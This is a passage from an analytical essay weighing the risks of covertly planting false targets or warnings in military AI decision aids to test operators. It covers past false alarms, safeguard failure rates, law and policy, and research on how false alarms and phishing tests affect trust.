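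The drill revealed that one mistaken officer could alarm a whole state, and that the agency had no quick way to correct the error. The agency could have found both weaknesses by reading its own procedures, without exposing the public to them. Someone could argue that the drill succeeded as a test, because an announced drill might not have revealed either weakness.

The 38-minute delay in Hawaii matters even for the safest proposed use of planted cues, in which the system would hold an analyst's approval for an hour. A delay that long would fit within the hour, but with only 22 minutes to spare. The officials in Hawaii also knew exactly who had received the false message and what it said. If a planted target had passed through several offices, a tester might not know who had received it or what they had been told.

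### Why the usual remedies do not suit a secret test

After most of these incidents, investigators wanted test signals to look or sound different from real ones. The *Saratoga* inquiry called for separate terms for drills and real firing. NORAD removed the missile counts from its line checks. The FCC wanted alert software to distinguish test messages from real alerts more clearly.

Operators must not be able to tell a planted cue from a real one, so the tester has to withhold the most obvious safeguard, a label marking the cue as a test, from at least the operator being tested. It may still be possible to show the label to everyone who receives the operator's decision, but whether this can be done reliably is a separate question. The *Saratoga* case suggests that the label must reach the last person who can act, not just the officers in charge.

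A hidden label also doesn't help people outside the military who see the response. After the 1979 alert, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The National Security Archive says it is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had detected the alert or Brezhnev's government had only read about it in the press. This danger is serious when a false cue can cause bombers or ships to move, but it hardly arises if the cue goes no further than an analyst.

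### The reply that these failures are preventable

Supporters of live injection can reply that all of these failures have known remedies. GAO described the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 as preventable. The FCC found that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert in Hawaii and the delay in correcting it. A competent test would start by assigning someone to watch how people respond to the false signal and withdraw it before they act, a job no one had in any of these cases.

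The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980), a memo to the Secretary of Defense, describes a harmless case during tests at a new warning radar in March 1980. A simulated target was mistaken for a real one, and NORAD convened a conference within about a minute. A NORAD general attended the test, and the staff followed their procedures exactly. But the radar was not yet in service, so nobody was relying on it for warning.

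I would give this reply more weight if organisations had reliably learned from earlier failures. A test tape caused a false warning in 1962, and NORAD was still running simulated attacks on its live computers in 1979. The Naval Safety Command notes that a *Saratoga* jet accidentally shot down a US Air Force plane during an exercise in 1987, five years before the missile launch. It says assumptions and informal communication were major factors in both incidents. Decades after the launch, despite better hardware and standard checklists, the command was still seeing near misses from the same problems.

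Money and attention can also run short, as when NORAD was refused a separate test computer. Bowsher (1985), in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, blamed the earlier alarms on "lax test procedures" as well as the faulty chip, and told Congress that false events had still not stopped. A planned test could avoid these particular mistakes, but only if the people running it kept up their precautions after months without a problem, which takes the same kind of vigilance the test is meant to measure in operators.

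### Why the cases give no accident rate

These incidents are known because they went wrong. Thousands of other exercises must have ended without anyone mistaking them for the real thing, and those rarely lead to an inquiry or a newspaper story. A handful of failures therefore does not show that simulated signals usually cause harm.

The list of failures is incomplete too. The National Security Archive says that some false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis remained almost unknown for many years, and that a false alert in May 1980 became public only through declassified documents. Hart and Goldwater found that before June 1980 NORAD kept no records of how often its computers or communications equipment sent false information, though its spokesmen guessed that it happened two or three times a year.

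After the 1979 alert, the military set up a unit to keep test data out of its live warning systems. Smith reports in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality* that the unit oversees about 150 test and exercise configurations a year and has had no incident since 1980. This is the nearest thing to a count of successes. At that pace, thirty years would include 4,500 configurations. If the risk was the same each time, no incidents in that many configurations would make an incident rate above about one in 1,500 unlikely, by the same 5% threshold used for catch rates.

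That would be an impressive record, but it is the unit's own account. According to the same article, commanders notified the president in 1979, which the declassified record contradicts. The unit puts all the participants on a conference call so that everyone knows what the others are doing, and it considers its job done when national defence agencies never see the test data. Its record is evidence that careful people can keep simulated attacks away from a live watch for decades, but we cannot infer from it how often they would fail if they had to show the watch false cues and then withdraw them.

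## Whether safeguards can stop a false cue before anyone acts on it

An analyst might be reviewing target nominations for strikes two days away when a tester changes the aid's label on a real grain store to "missile depot" and leaves the imagery unchanged. If the analyst approves the nomination without opening the image, the test has found a lapse, but the grain store is also closer to being put on a strike list.

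After that approval, several safeguards can still prevent a bombing, but each can fail. Before relying on them, an armed force would have to know roughly how often they all fail at once.

### From insertion to reveal

The tester's plan should go to a commander who is responsible for the strikes and to someone who knows which offices will handle the nomination afterwards. These reviewers can insist on a cue that would do little harm if every later check failed, such as a wrong label on an abandoned warehouse or on a building that no available weapon can reach. They could also choose a site on the no-strike list, the register of hospitals, schools and other places that the force must not attack, because a later check should then reject it. But these precautions depend on accurate records. Families may have moved into a warehouse still listed as abandoned, and the information on the school at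 Minab was reportedly out of date.

The tester must also decide where the false label enters. If it enters near the sensors, every system further along receives it, including displays in other units. If the tester changes only what one analyst's screen shows, everyone else still has the true label, and the false one can spread only through what the analyst does. That is much safer but harder to keep secret. A colleague who opens the same nomination will see it labelled as a grain store, and the two may work out that this is a test, or they may decide that the colleague's screen is faulty.

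A hidden tag can mark the label as planted. The analyst's screen does not show the tag, but the software that passes nominations to other offices reads it. The tag disappears if the analyst reads the coordinates out over the phone, pastes a screenshot into a briefing or types the nomination into an older database. An analyst who thinks the depot is real has good reason to do any of these things.

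Software can also block the approval. The analyst presses "approve" and sees the usual confirmation, but the software does not send the nomination on. Engineers could have it block only nominations tagged as false, but then a lost tag would let the grain store through. Or they could have it block every nomination that is not on a separate list of genuine ones. A fault would then hold back real nominations. An office working two days ahead could probably tolerate that, but an air defence crew could not, because the same fault might stop it from firing at a real missile.

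Pressing "approve" should also trigger the reveal, much as Hunter and colleagues would alert a doctor who tries to send a faulty email. But the analyst can act on the label without pressing anything, for example by asking a drone crew to take a closer look, or may leave the nomination open for someone on the next shift. The software must therefore withdraw the cue by a set deadline, even if nobody has made a decision.

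Analysts who reject the false label also need to be told that it was planted. Otherwise they may report a fault in the aid, and engineers may try to fix a problem that does not exist. If the developer retrains the aid on analysts' decisions, someone also has to remove the planted label from those records.

A human observer who knows which cue is false can stop the test if the analyst does something the designers did not foresee. But the observer can't hear every phone call, and may miss what happens at one desk while watching ten.

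The test should stop when a real threat appears, and every planted cue should disappear from every display. Someone must first recognise the threat, possibly with the same aid that the tester has just made less reliable, and remember that a test is running. NORAD was slow to disconnect its simulated radar feed on 11 September 2001.

### Simulated tracks on working warships

Armed forces already show simulated objects on operational equipment for training. One of the more detailed public descriptions concerns the US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System, which connects a ship's sensors and weapons to defend it against cruise missiles. Ballard, Elwell and colleagues (2002) explain in *Simulation Approaches for Supporting Tactical System Development* that the trainer for the system's first version deliberately did not allow training during tactical operations, so simulated and real data were never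 in use at the same time.

For the next version, engineers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory devised a way to train while the ship was under way and its tactical systems were running. They marked each simulated object as a training track (a track is a system's record of one detected object) and fed it into the network that ships use to share radar data. The network's messages and the ship's combat system already had a way to identify training tracks, so both systems could distinguish simulated tracks from live ones and handle them differently. The laboratory demonstrated the basic idea in an experiment in the autumn of 2000.

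This is close to the hidden tag that live injection would need. It suggests that the engineering is feasible, but it does not show that the tag is reliable enough. Ballard and colleagues give no failure rate and do not explain what happens if an operator tries to fire at a training track. If a simulated missile lost its marker, a crew in training might still recognise it, but a crew under live injection would have no reason to suspect it.

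The training tracks were also invented objects, which other systems can safely ignore. A wrong label on a real object is harder to contain. If a tester marks a real airliner as hostile and tags the whole track as simulated, any system that discards simulated tracks will discard the airliner's track. The tag has to apply only to the false label, and every system that receives the track has to restore the true label. Equipment designed to filter out invented targets may not be able to do that.

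Tactical data links, the radio networks that ships, aircraft and batteries use to exchange tracks, raise a similar problem. Link 16, NATO's main one, has message fields for marking a track as simulated or as part of an exercise. Much less is public about how each receiving system treats a marked track, or how often markers are lost between systems of different ages. A tester would need to know this for every unit on the network.

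The US Missile Defense Agency has pursued the most ambitious version, which it calls concurrent test, training and operations and which is meant to let crews train and engineers run tests while the missile defence system stays on alert. There appears to be no public account of how the system separates test data from live data or how reliably it has done so. The agency also runs tests away from the live system, where a mistake is much less likely to reach a crew on watch. Defense Daily describes a ground test in which the agency linked laboratories across the United States and reconstructed an earlier flight test on their equipment.

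All these systems are for labelled drills or engineering tests. There is no public account of one that hides the marker from the operator but shows it to everyone else.

### How many cues would escape

A planted cue escapes if someone outside the test treats it as real after the operator has accepted it. If N is the number of cues planted, m the share that operators accept, and b the chance that every barrier fails for an accepted cue, then:

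expected escapes = N × m × b

Ten crews that each see two planted errors a day will see 2,000 in 100 days. If they accept 30%, the barriers have to stop 600. If the barriers fail 1 time in 1,000, the expected number of errors that get through is 0.6, and the chance of at least one is about 45%. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, that chance falls to about 0.6%. An error that gets through doesn't necessarily kill anyone, because an officer further along may still question the target.

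The risk is greatest with the crews that most need testing. At the higher failure rate, expected escapes would rise from 0.2 for crews that accept 10% of planted errors to 1.6 for crews that accept 80%. The tester does not know a crew's acceptance rate beforehand, so it would be prudent to plan as though the crew will accept every planted error.

Supporters can compare these figures with the errors that get through anyway. Over the same 100 days, the ten crews review about 200,000 cues. If the aid gets one in 1,000 wrong, it makes 200 natural errors, and crews that approve 30% of errors approve 60 of them. The 0.6 wrong approvals that the test is expected to add look small next to those 60. If the test lowered the approval rate to 29%, it would prevent two wrong approvals over the next 100 days, more than three times the number it was expected to cause.

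The comparison looks worse for a more accurate aid. If only one cue in 10,000 is wrong, the crews see 20 natural errors in 100 days and approve six of them. An improvement of one percentage point would then prevent only 0.2 wrong approvals in that time, and it would have to last 300 days to make up for the 0.6 escapes. Yet the case for planting false cues is strongest for these aids. Any such improvement is also unproven.

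The formula also leaves out harm that can occur without the operator accepting the false cue. A neighbouring unit might react to a false track before the operator has decided. A suppressed warning gives the operator nothing to accept, because the danger comes from a real threat that the operator has not noticed.

### When barriers fail together

Multiplying the barriers' failure rates gives the correct b only if the failure of one barrier doesn't make the others more likely to fail. For example, if the block, the reveal and the observer each fail once in 100 times, multiplying gives a one-in-a-million chance that all three fail, or 0.0006 expected escapes from the 600 accepted cues.

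Suppose instead that one in ten of these failures has a cause that disables all three barriers. For instance, the block, the reveal and the observer's screen might all rely on a tag that is missing. Then b is about 1 in 1,000, and the expected number of escapes is back to 0.6. Multiplying the three failure rates made the test look a thousand times safer than it was. A fourth barrier that relied on the same tag would hardly help.

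Barriers that use different technology can still fail from the same cause. Within a few minutes, a sudden attack might overload the network that carries the reveal, draw the observer away and push commanders to shorten the usual hold on approvals. Relying on one person to relay messages is another weak point. The *Saratoga*'s launcher crew could check its orders only with the mistaken operator who had passed them on.

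An armed force can reduce this problem by choosing barriers that depend on different things. The office that assigns aircraft could keep its own list of planted targets and check coordinates against it, which would catch the grain store even if its tag had been lost. The tester could also plant nominations only in areas where commanders have already called off all strikes, without telling the analysts. The grain store would then be hit only if the tag was lost, the office missed the match and someone ordered a new strike in that area. These failures might still not be fully independent, since all of them are more likely in a hurried or badly run headquarters.

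### Hours, seconds and nuclear warnings

With two days before a strike, people can correct many kinds of failure. If the software misses the grain store, the observer can phone the next office, and that office can phone the squadron. But they have only until the earliest moment anyone could act on the approval, which may come much sooner than the schedule suggests. A commander who learns of a missile depot might decide to hit it that night. The force would therefore have to exclude urgent nominations from the test and prevent anyone from moving a planted one to an earlier time.

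An air defence crew does not have that much time. In ten seconds, a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers three kilometres. A human observer could hardly notice a mistake, decide to intervene and reach the crew in that time. Safety therefore depends almost entirely on an automatic block, which must apply only to the planted track because locking the whole launcher would leave the crew defenceless.

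Even a perfect block on firing would not prevent every harmful action. The ship might still turn, launch decoys or point a radar at empty sky. Its crew might spend the ten seconds before the reveal on the false track while a real missile approaches from another direction.

Some defensive weapons can also fire without an operator's approval unless the person supervising them intervenes. With these weapons, a safeguard that reveals the cue is false when the operator accepts it would never trigger, because the operator has nothing to accept. The false cue could be safe only if it appeared on the operator's display without reaching the part of the system that selects targets.

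Nuclear warning leaves a little more time than missile defence at sea, and crews can reverse some early steps, as they did in 1980 when they shut down the bombers' engines. But the possible harm is so large that even 0.006 expected escapes would be hard to accept. None of the barriers above would reassure a foreign government that saw the preparations. Hunter and colleagues rule out live drills in nuclear warning, and the calculation supports that conclusion.

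### The duty to verify targets

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions is a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are not civilians or civilian objects. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it. The International Committee of the Red Cross regards these duties as customary law, which binds states that have not joined the treaty.

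The article does not mention tests, so it neither permits nor forbids planted cues as such. Supporters could argue that planted cues help a commander comply, because if analysts have stopped opening the imagery, the force is not doing everything feasible to verify its targets, and a commander who never checks may not find out. But the duty does not require this method, and a commander who could learn the same thing from an exercise would have trouble arguing that the law called for deceiving analysts during live operations.

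Opponents have the stronger argument once a planted cue gets past the safeguards. After a natural error, a force can say that it checked with the information it had, but when the cue was planted, somebody in the force knew from the start that the "missile depot" was a grain store. The force would find it very hard to argue that it had done everything feasible to verify the target when it had falsified the information itself and failed to correct it in time. It is unclear how a court would divide responsibility among the tester, the commander who approved the test and the analyst.

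If the barriers work, nobody attacks the grain store and the duty to verify is probably not breached. But Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians in military operations, which is a broader duty than the rules on individual attacks. A lawyer could argue that planting false targets with poorly tested barriers violates this duty even if nobody is hurt. The argument seems reasonable, though it would apply the rule in a new way.

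### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The main US policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect that January. The White House has since directed the Pentagon, in a memorandum, to review and update it within 90 days. The update was still pending in late July 2026, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, so a newer version may have replaced the 2023 text.

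The 2023 directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. The semi-autonomous category includes those that bring potential targets to an operator's attention or rank them, so the directive clearly covers an aid built into an air defence battery. It excludes systems that are not weapon systems, but it is debatable whether this exclusion applies to a separate intelligence platform that only nominates targets. If so, the directive offers the least guidance on analysts' use of these platforms, which is where planting false cues in live operations is most plausible.

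The directive does not mention planting false outputs. It defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, as opposed to testing, exercises or experiments. Planting false outputs during live operations would be both a test and operational use, and the definition does not address cases that are both.

Several requirements would still make such a test difficult. For example, the interface must "provide transparent feedback on system status" so that operators can make informed decisions about targets. A screen that hides a test from the person deciding whether to fire seems to conflict with that requirement. Supporters might answer that the system is working normally and only one label is false, but that reading is strained if the operator's decision depends on the label.

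Commanders must also use these weapons consistently with their design, testing and operator training. After a weapon's initial operational testing, any change to it needs further testing to confirm that critical safety features still work. The developer would have to build in any means of planting false tracks, and testers would have to examine it like any other change. A unit could not properly add one on its own initiative.

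Other parts of the directive support some kind of test. It lists human error and faulty interaction between people and machines among the causes of failure, and it calls for monitoring after a weapon enters service. It also requires the armed services to certify that operators are trained to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A catch rate could help support that certification. But Just Security notes that the phrase has no agreed definition, and that US diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. The directive therefore gives commanders no standard for deciding whether a catch rate of 80% is good enough.

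A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June 2026 would require fail-safes, a way for people to intervene, and records of how systems selected targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also create a central record of failures and near misses, which would presumably include a planted cue that got past two barriers before the third stopped it. The draft would prohibit using AI and autonomy for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but that ban would not settle whether testers may plant false warnings for people to judge.

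*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog, based partly on what officials said. The watchdog found that Pentagon AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. This finding concerns the guidelines in general, not test barriers, but it is a reason to ask programmes for evidence that their barriers work, in addition to a document requiring them.

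### What evidence would be enough

An armed force could first find out where a cue goes by sending a labelled test nomination through the real system, with everyone informed, and tracing every database, display, briefing and person it reached. If it reached any that the tester had not listed, the force would have no basis for planting a false cue in secret.

Engineers could then try to defeat the barriers on an isolated copy of the system. They could strip the tag, cut the network, send a cue during a simulated attack and remove the observer without warning. After each failure, they should measure how long it takes to withdraw every copy of the cue and compare that with how soon someone could have acted on it.

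Testers should also record every time a single barrier fails, even when another one stops the cue. If the block and the reveal each fail once in 100 trials, and their failures are independent, they should fail together about once in 10,000. If they fail together once in 1,000, the failures probably share a cause. Testers with these records would find the weakness long before every barrier failed at once.

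Someone outside the unit should judge the results, because the people who built the test will want to use it. In the United States, the natural choice is the Pentagon's office for operational testing, which the Senate draft would put in charge of checking autonomous systems under realistic conditions. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

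To support a claim that the barriers fail less than once in 1,000 cues, at the usual 5% threshold, they would have to stop about 3,000 test cues in a row. For a claim of less than once in 100,000, they would have to stop about 300,000. The US unit that keeps test data out of live warning systems handles about 150 configurations a year. At one cue per configuration, it would need about 2,000 years without a failure to support the stricter claim.

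A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 is believable only where software or physical separation can stop the false cue without relying on someone to notice the mistake and make a call. Engineers can run 300,000 automated trials of a software block, but they cannot stage that many realistic phone calls between tired analysts. The automated trials will still miss any fault that the test copy does not reproduce.

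## What false cues do to crews' decisions and trust

Even if the safeguards stop every planted cue before it leads to a strike, each one takes up the crew's time. If repeated often enough, planted cues might also make a crew slower to act on a real warning, less willing to follow the aid when it is right, or less willing to believe its commanders.

Nobody seems to have measured how planted errors from a military aid affect crews' decisions and trust. The closest evidence comes from accidental false alarms and from the simulated phishing emails that many employers send their staff.

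### Time taken from real work

If it takes three minutes to assess a planted error and read the reveal, the 2,000 errors that ten crews would see in 100 days take 100 hours from real work, or six minutes a day for each crew. An office reviewing strikes two days ahead could easily spare that time, but an air defence crew under attack could not spare even the three minutes for a single error.

The indirect burden could be much larger. In the earlier worked example, planting false cues raised a crew's needless challenges from 3 a day to 34. At two minutes each, the extra challenges would take the ten crews about 1,000 hours.

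Covert tests also take up other people's time. Google's *On Fire Drills and Phishing Tests* (2024), which argues against covert email tests, says that staff overwhelm the company's security team with thousands of needless reports during such tests.

### Whether crews start to dismiss real warnings

People who have heard many false alarms may respond slowly to a true one or ignore it, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Dixon and colleagues found this effect in an Army-funded experiment with 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while they watched a gauge for failures. Some had an aid that spoke when it detected a failure. One version of the aid was always right. Another never missed a failure but raised 32 false alarms in 80 half-minute trials. A third raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

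Students whose aid raised false alarms took 1.69 seconds on average to respond to a correct alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect aid. They still agreed with 93% of the correct alarms, so they were mostly double-checking the aid rather than ignoring it. Students whose aid missed failures responded to its alarms as fast as those with the perfect aid.

The false alarms also affected what students did when the aid gave no alarm. These students steered worse than those with the perfect aid, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. Despite this extra checking, which a commander might welcome, they were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students who had no aid.

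If this carries over to crews, invented threats and false "hostile" labels would do more damage than false "friendly" labels, which are more like misses. A delay of 1.3 seconds hardly matters to an analyst with an hour to decide, but a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers nearly 400 metres in that time. The experiment probably overstates the effect for target nominations, because 44% of the aid's alarms in the experiment were false, while a tester might plant errors in only 1% of nominations. This may not apply to missile warnings, because real ones are so rare that a handful of planted ones could outnumber them.

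Experienced operators do not always react as the students did. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 alerts at five air traffic control facilities, each warning that two aircraft might come too close. About 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late. They had often acted before the alert sounded, so they were evidently watching the traffic. A crew that relies on its aid for the first sign of a threat does not have that protection.

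Studies of tornado warnings in the United States disagree about whether false alarms make people respond less to later warnings. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed residents of the Southeast and found that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by the economists Simmons and Sutter, found strong evidence that tornadoes killed and injured more people where recent false alarms had been more common, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. What people say in a survey may differ from what they do during a warning, which is a reason to give the casualty figures more weight. But places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that a statistical model misses.

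The best wartime evidence comes from Ukraine. In *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023) used location data from 17 million mobile devices to see how people moved after more than 3,000 air-raid alerts. People rushed for shelter in the first months of the war, but by the summer of 2022 they responded much less. Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that 8% to 15% of the civilian casualties in the later months could have been avoided if the early response had lasted. Reuters reported in June 2026 that some Ukrainians were choosing to ignore the sirens (*After narrow escape, air raid sirens spark panic for a Kyiv child*).

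The decline in response also occurred where alerts had been more accurate, so false alarms did not explain it. The response was weakest where people had recently spent a long time under alert. If crews tire in the same way, planted warnings would do harm by adding to the number of alerts, even if the crew never doubted one of them. But civilians, who must abandon what they are doing for each siren, may tire faster than a crew whose job is to respond.

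None of these false alarms was deliberate, but a crew that knows about planted cues has an extra reason for doubt because someone is trying to fool it. At the error rates in the worked example, ten out of every eleven errors are planted, so an analyst who spots a wrong label can be about 91% sure that it is a test. The analyst will probably still reject the label, but may not bother to warn anyone that the aid has begun to mistake fuel tankers for launchers.

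Something similar happens when companies test employees with fake scam emails. For *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 employees of a Swiss company that had run such tests for years. Some thought that nearly all the scam emails they saw at work were tests, which they could fail without much consequence. One was certain that two of the emails were bad and opened them anyway. Others mistook a test for a real attack that the company's software had stopped.

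### Trust in the aid

An operator's trust in an aid is justified when it matches the aid's reliability at the task, so the aim is neither to maximize trust nor to minimize it. An analyst might rightly accept an aid's labels at noon and doubt them in low sunlight.

Planted errors make the aid look less reliable than it is. In the worked example, an operator who blamed the aid for every planted error would think it makes eleven times as many errors as it does, and might then reject good advice.

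The reveal should correct this impression by identifying the errors that the operator ought to discount, but whether it does is unknown. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable, and often so annoying, that people may come to see the whole aid as error-prone. Their students still hesitated even though they learned after every trial whether they had answered correctly. But the aid had made those errors itself, so the students had good reason to stay wary.

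Telling the crew about a false cue early at least limits how long they hold a mistaken impression of the aid. If the tester waits until the end of the shift, the crew may review most of its 200 nominations with too little trust in the aid.

Failing a test could also make an operator depend more on the aid. *Understanding Is Key* describes research in which people preferred to do a task themselves when they had more confidence in their own ability than in the automation. An analyst who has just approved three planted errors may lose that confidence and defer to the aid more. Feedback that shows the analyst what to look for in the image seems less likely to have this effect than a message that only records a failure.

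Commanders could also tell operators how often the aid is wrong, on which objects, and how many errors the testers have added. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), two of whom were serving US officers, argue in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* that people judge risks more accurately when they know how likely those risks are. They want forces to monitor operators as well as the AI, much as air forces continually evaluate aircrew, but they do not propose deceiving anyone.

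### Trust in commanders and the record of fake scam emails

Employers send fake phishing emails to see who clicks a link or enters a password. This is the best-documented form of covert testing at work, and it has already gone wrong in the US Army.

In February 2014, as a test, an Army commander emailed fewer than 100 people a false warning of a security breach in their retirement accounts. Many of them forwarded it to warn colleagues, and it reached thousands of people at the Pentagon, the FBI and other agencies, according to Defense One's *Out-of-control Army phishing test results in new guidelines* (2014). Worried savers flooded the plan with calls. The Pentagon's information office did not know the email was a test, and the call centre was still hearing from confused account holders in mid-March, according to The Washington Post's *Army pleased its fake phishing got no bites* (2014).

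The retirement plan had suffered a real breach in 2011, so the warning was believable. Internal emails obtained by Nextgov (*It Took Feds 13 Days to Unravel a TSP Cyber Hoax*, 2014) show that the plan's staff traced the message to Army systems within about nine days but needed 13 to get confirmation that it was an exercise.

Nobody clicked on the fake website, so the staff passed by the commander's own measure. The alarm spread because they conscientiously warned others about the suspicious message. A crew that catches a planted error may likewise warn other units before learning that the error was a test. The Army did not discipline the commander, since no rules covered such tests, but it began to require approval for them. The Justice Department once used the same retirement-plan lure on its own employees. According to ABA Journal's *Justice Department Hoaxes Employees in Security Test*,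 a security specialist in one US attorney's office sent out an urgent mass warning about that email too.

The benefits that might justify such trouble have been modest in the largest trials of simulated phishing. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), followed more than 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that showing training material to those who failed a test could make them more likely to fail later ones. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), analysed eight months of tests on 19,789 staff at UC San Diego Health. Staff who clicked on a bad link saw either training material or, in the control group, an ordinary error page. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds.

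The 2024 Swiss trial, in which 4,554 employees received three fake emails over six weeks, was more encouraging. Among those who gave their password to at least one, 7.9% of the control group fell for all three, compared with 0.7% of people who had seen training material after a failure and 1.5% of people who were only warned that a second failure would mean compulsory training. The control group was never told that it had failed, so being told seems to help, and the content of the training adds little. Lain and colleagues suspect that the reminder wears off, which could explain why trials with longer gaps between emails found less benefit.

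A planted cue reminds operators at the moment of the mistake, so it might work in the same way. But these employees had no aid to overrule, and the trials compared different responses to a failed test rather than comparing staff who received fake emails with staff who received none.

Employees react differently to phishing tests. Google says that its employees feel the security team is "tricking them", which makes them less likely to cooperate when the team needs quick action in a real incident. *Should you phish your own employees?* (Bentham's Gaze, 2017) argues that the tests damage trust because the employer keeps probing its staff for weakness, usually while posing as a colleague. A Canadian health board angered staff with a fake offer of paid leave, according to ITPro's *They risk damaging confidence*. Most of the Swiss employees interviewed approved of the tests, but their company had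 run them for years, and only 25 of about 200 people invited agreed to talk.

How much people resent a phishing test seems to depend a good deal on the bait. They resent a false promise of leave or a false threat to their savings more than a routine request to reset a password. A similarly upsetting cue in a military operation would be a planted report that friendly troops were under fire. A crew that had rushed to help might not forgive the tester, even if the tester quickly told them the report was false.

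### Punishment and hidden mistakes

The tester records how crews respond to planted cues, but crews can hide their natural errors, and they have a reason to do so if commanders punish people for failing the test. Suppose an analyst realises an hour after approving a target nomination that the "depot" was a school. The force needs the analyst to report the error at once, but the analyst may hesitate after seeing a colleague lose a promotion over a planted one.

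The email trials did not measure whether people became less open about other mistakes. The Swiss warnings, which also went to the employee's manager, reduced repeat failures, so mild consequences can improve test results. Offering a box of chocolates for reporting suspicious emails made no detectable difference.

The US aviation authority tries to discourage pilots and controllers from concealing mistakes by generally waiving penalties for unintentional violations that they promptly report to NASA's confidential safety reporting program. The hospital in San Diego assured its staff that test results would not affect their employment. A military force could make the same promise and keep individual results out of personnel files, but it would still have to remove from targeting any analyst who approves nearly everything.

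### How much to tell the crew

Testers could give a crew no notice at all, as the Army commander did in 2014. This should give the least distorted first result, but it works only once, because the crew learns from the first reveal that such tests exist and rumour spreads the news. Because nobody has explained the limits of the testing, crew members may suspect that their missile warnings are being faked too. They also have good reason to feel deceived about the programme itself as well as the cue.

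The hospital and the Swiss company told staff that tests happened but not when, as airports do with the fictional weapons they show to screeners. Telling crews this lets them ask questions and learn the safeguards before the first test. It may also keep them checking on days when there is no test. But crews then have to work with a little suspicion all the time, and the catch rate measures how people perform when they know they may be tested.

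Commanders could instead announce the period in which they will plant cues, such as the first week of June. The crew can then take every cue as real for the rest of the year, which largely confines the cry-wolf problem to that week. But the crew will check more carefully than usual that week, so the catch rate will overstate how well they normally check. The test then reveals little more than a labelled drill would, and it still puts false information on a live display.

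The most defensible arrangement is probably to announce the programme, keep the timing secret, and promise never to plant certain cues. A commander could tell analysts that some nominations for later strikes will be false, but that every missile warning is real and all planting stops when the alert level rises. Analysts would still not know which nominations were false, but the programme would give nobody a reason to doubt a missile warning. One broken promise would ruin the arrangement, so the commander would need real control over everyone able to plant a cue.

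### When testing counts as research on service members

US rules treat the same deception very differently depending on its purpose. The Pentagon follows the Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects, which defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A commander who plants errors to find out whether one unit needs retraining is not doing research by this definition, but a team that randomly assigns units to test whether planting errors works in general is almost certainly doing research.

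The Common Rule also excludes authorised operational activities in support of defence missions, and lets each agency decide which activities qualify. The Pentagon could therefore classify many live false-cue tests as operations. This is rather perverse, because a careful trial would face a review board while a commander acting on a hunch might not.

The Common Rule normally requires informed consent for research. A review board can waive it if the risk is minimal, the study could not practicably be done without the waiver, and the waiver does not harm people's rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must also explain the study to participants afterwards. The Swiss researchers obtained a waiver from their university on similar grounds, then told participants about the study and let them withdraw their data. In San Diego, the board ruled that the analysis was not human-subjects research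 because the hospital was already collecting the data and had anonymized them.

US military research has a stricter consent requirement. Section 980 of Title 10 of the US Code bars the Pentagon from funding research on a person as an "experimental subject" unless that person gives informed consent in advance, with a narrow exception for some medical research. The Pentagon's 2020 instruction on human-subjects research applies this rule to studies that intervene with people mainly to learn the intervention's effects. A trial of planted cues is such a study, so a board probably could not waive consent as the Swiss one did.

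Researchers could still ask volunteers to agree beforehand to a study in which some cues will be false, without telling them which. The law would therefore encourage researchers to announce the programme and hide only the timing of the false cues. The instruction also forbids superiors from influencing a subordinate's decision to take part. If one of five analysts declines, the researchers must keep planted cues off that analyst's screen.

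Researchers also could not call a live air defence study low-risk because the crew is in danger anyway. Under the instruction, a board judges a study against the ordinary risks of daily life, which do not include the hazards of a job such as combat flying. The rules protect the people living at a planted target's coordinates less. Researchers collect no data about them, so they are not subjects and nobody asks for their consent.

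### How to tell whether trust has suffered

A force should start measuring crews' decisions and trust before anyone in the unit hears about the programme, and should track similar units that receive no planted cues over the same months. Otherwise it could mistake the effect of a new software version or a busy month for damage done by the tests.

The most urgent measure is how long crews take to act on true warnings. Real missile warnings are too rare to provide an average, but testers could time crews' responses to the many routine alerts they handle, such as an unidentified aircraft that someone must check. Testers could also log how often people ask whether an alert is real. If that question becomes common after the programme starts, the crew has begun to doubt its display.

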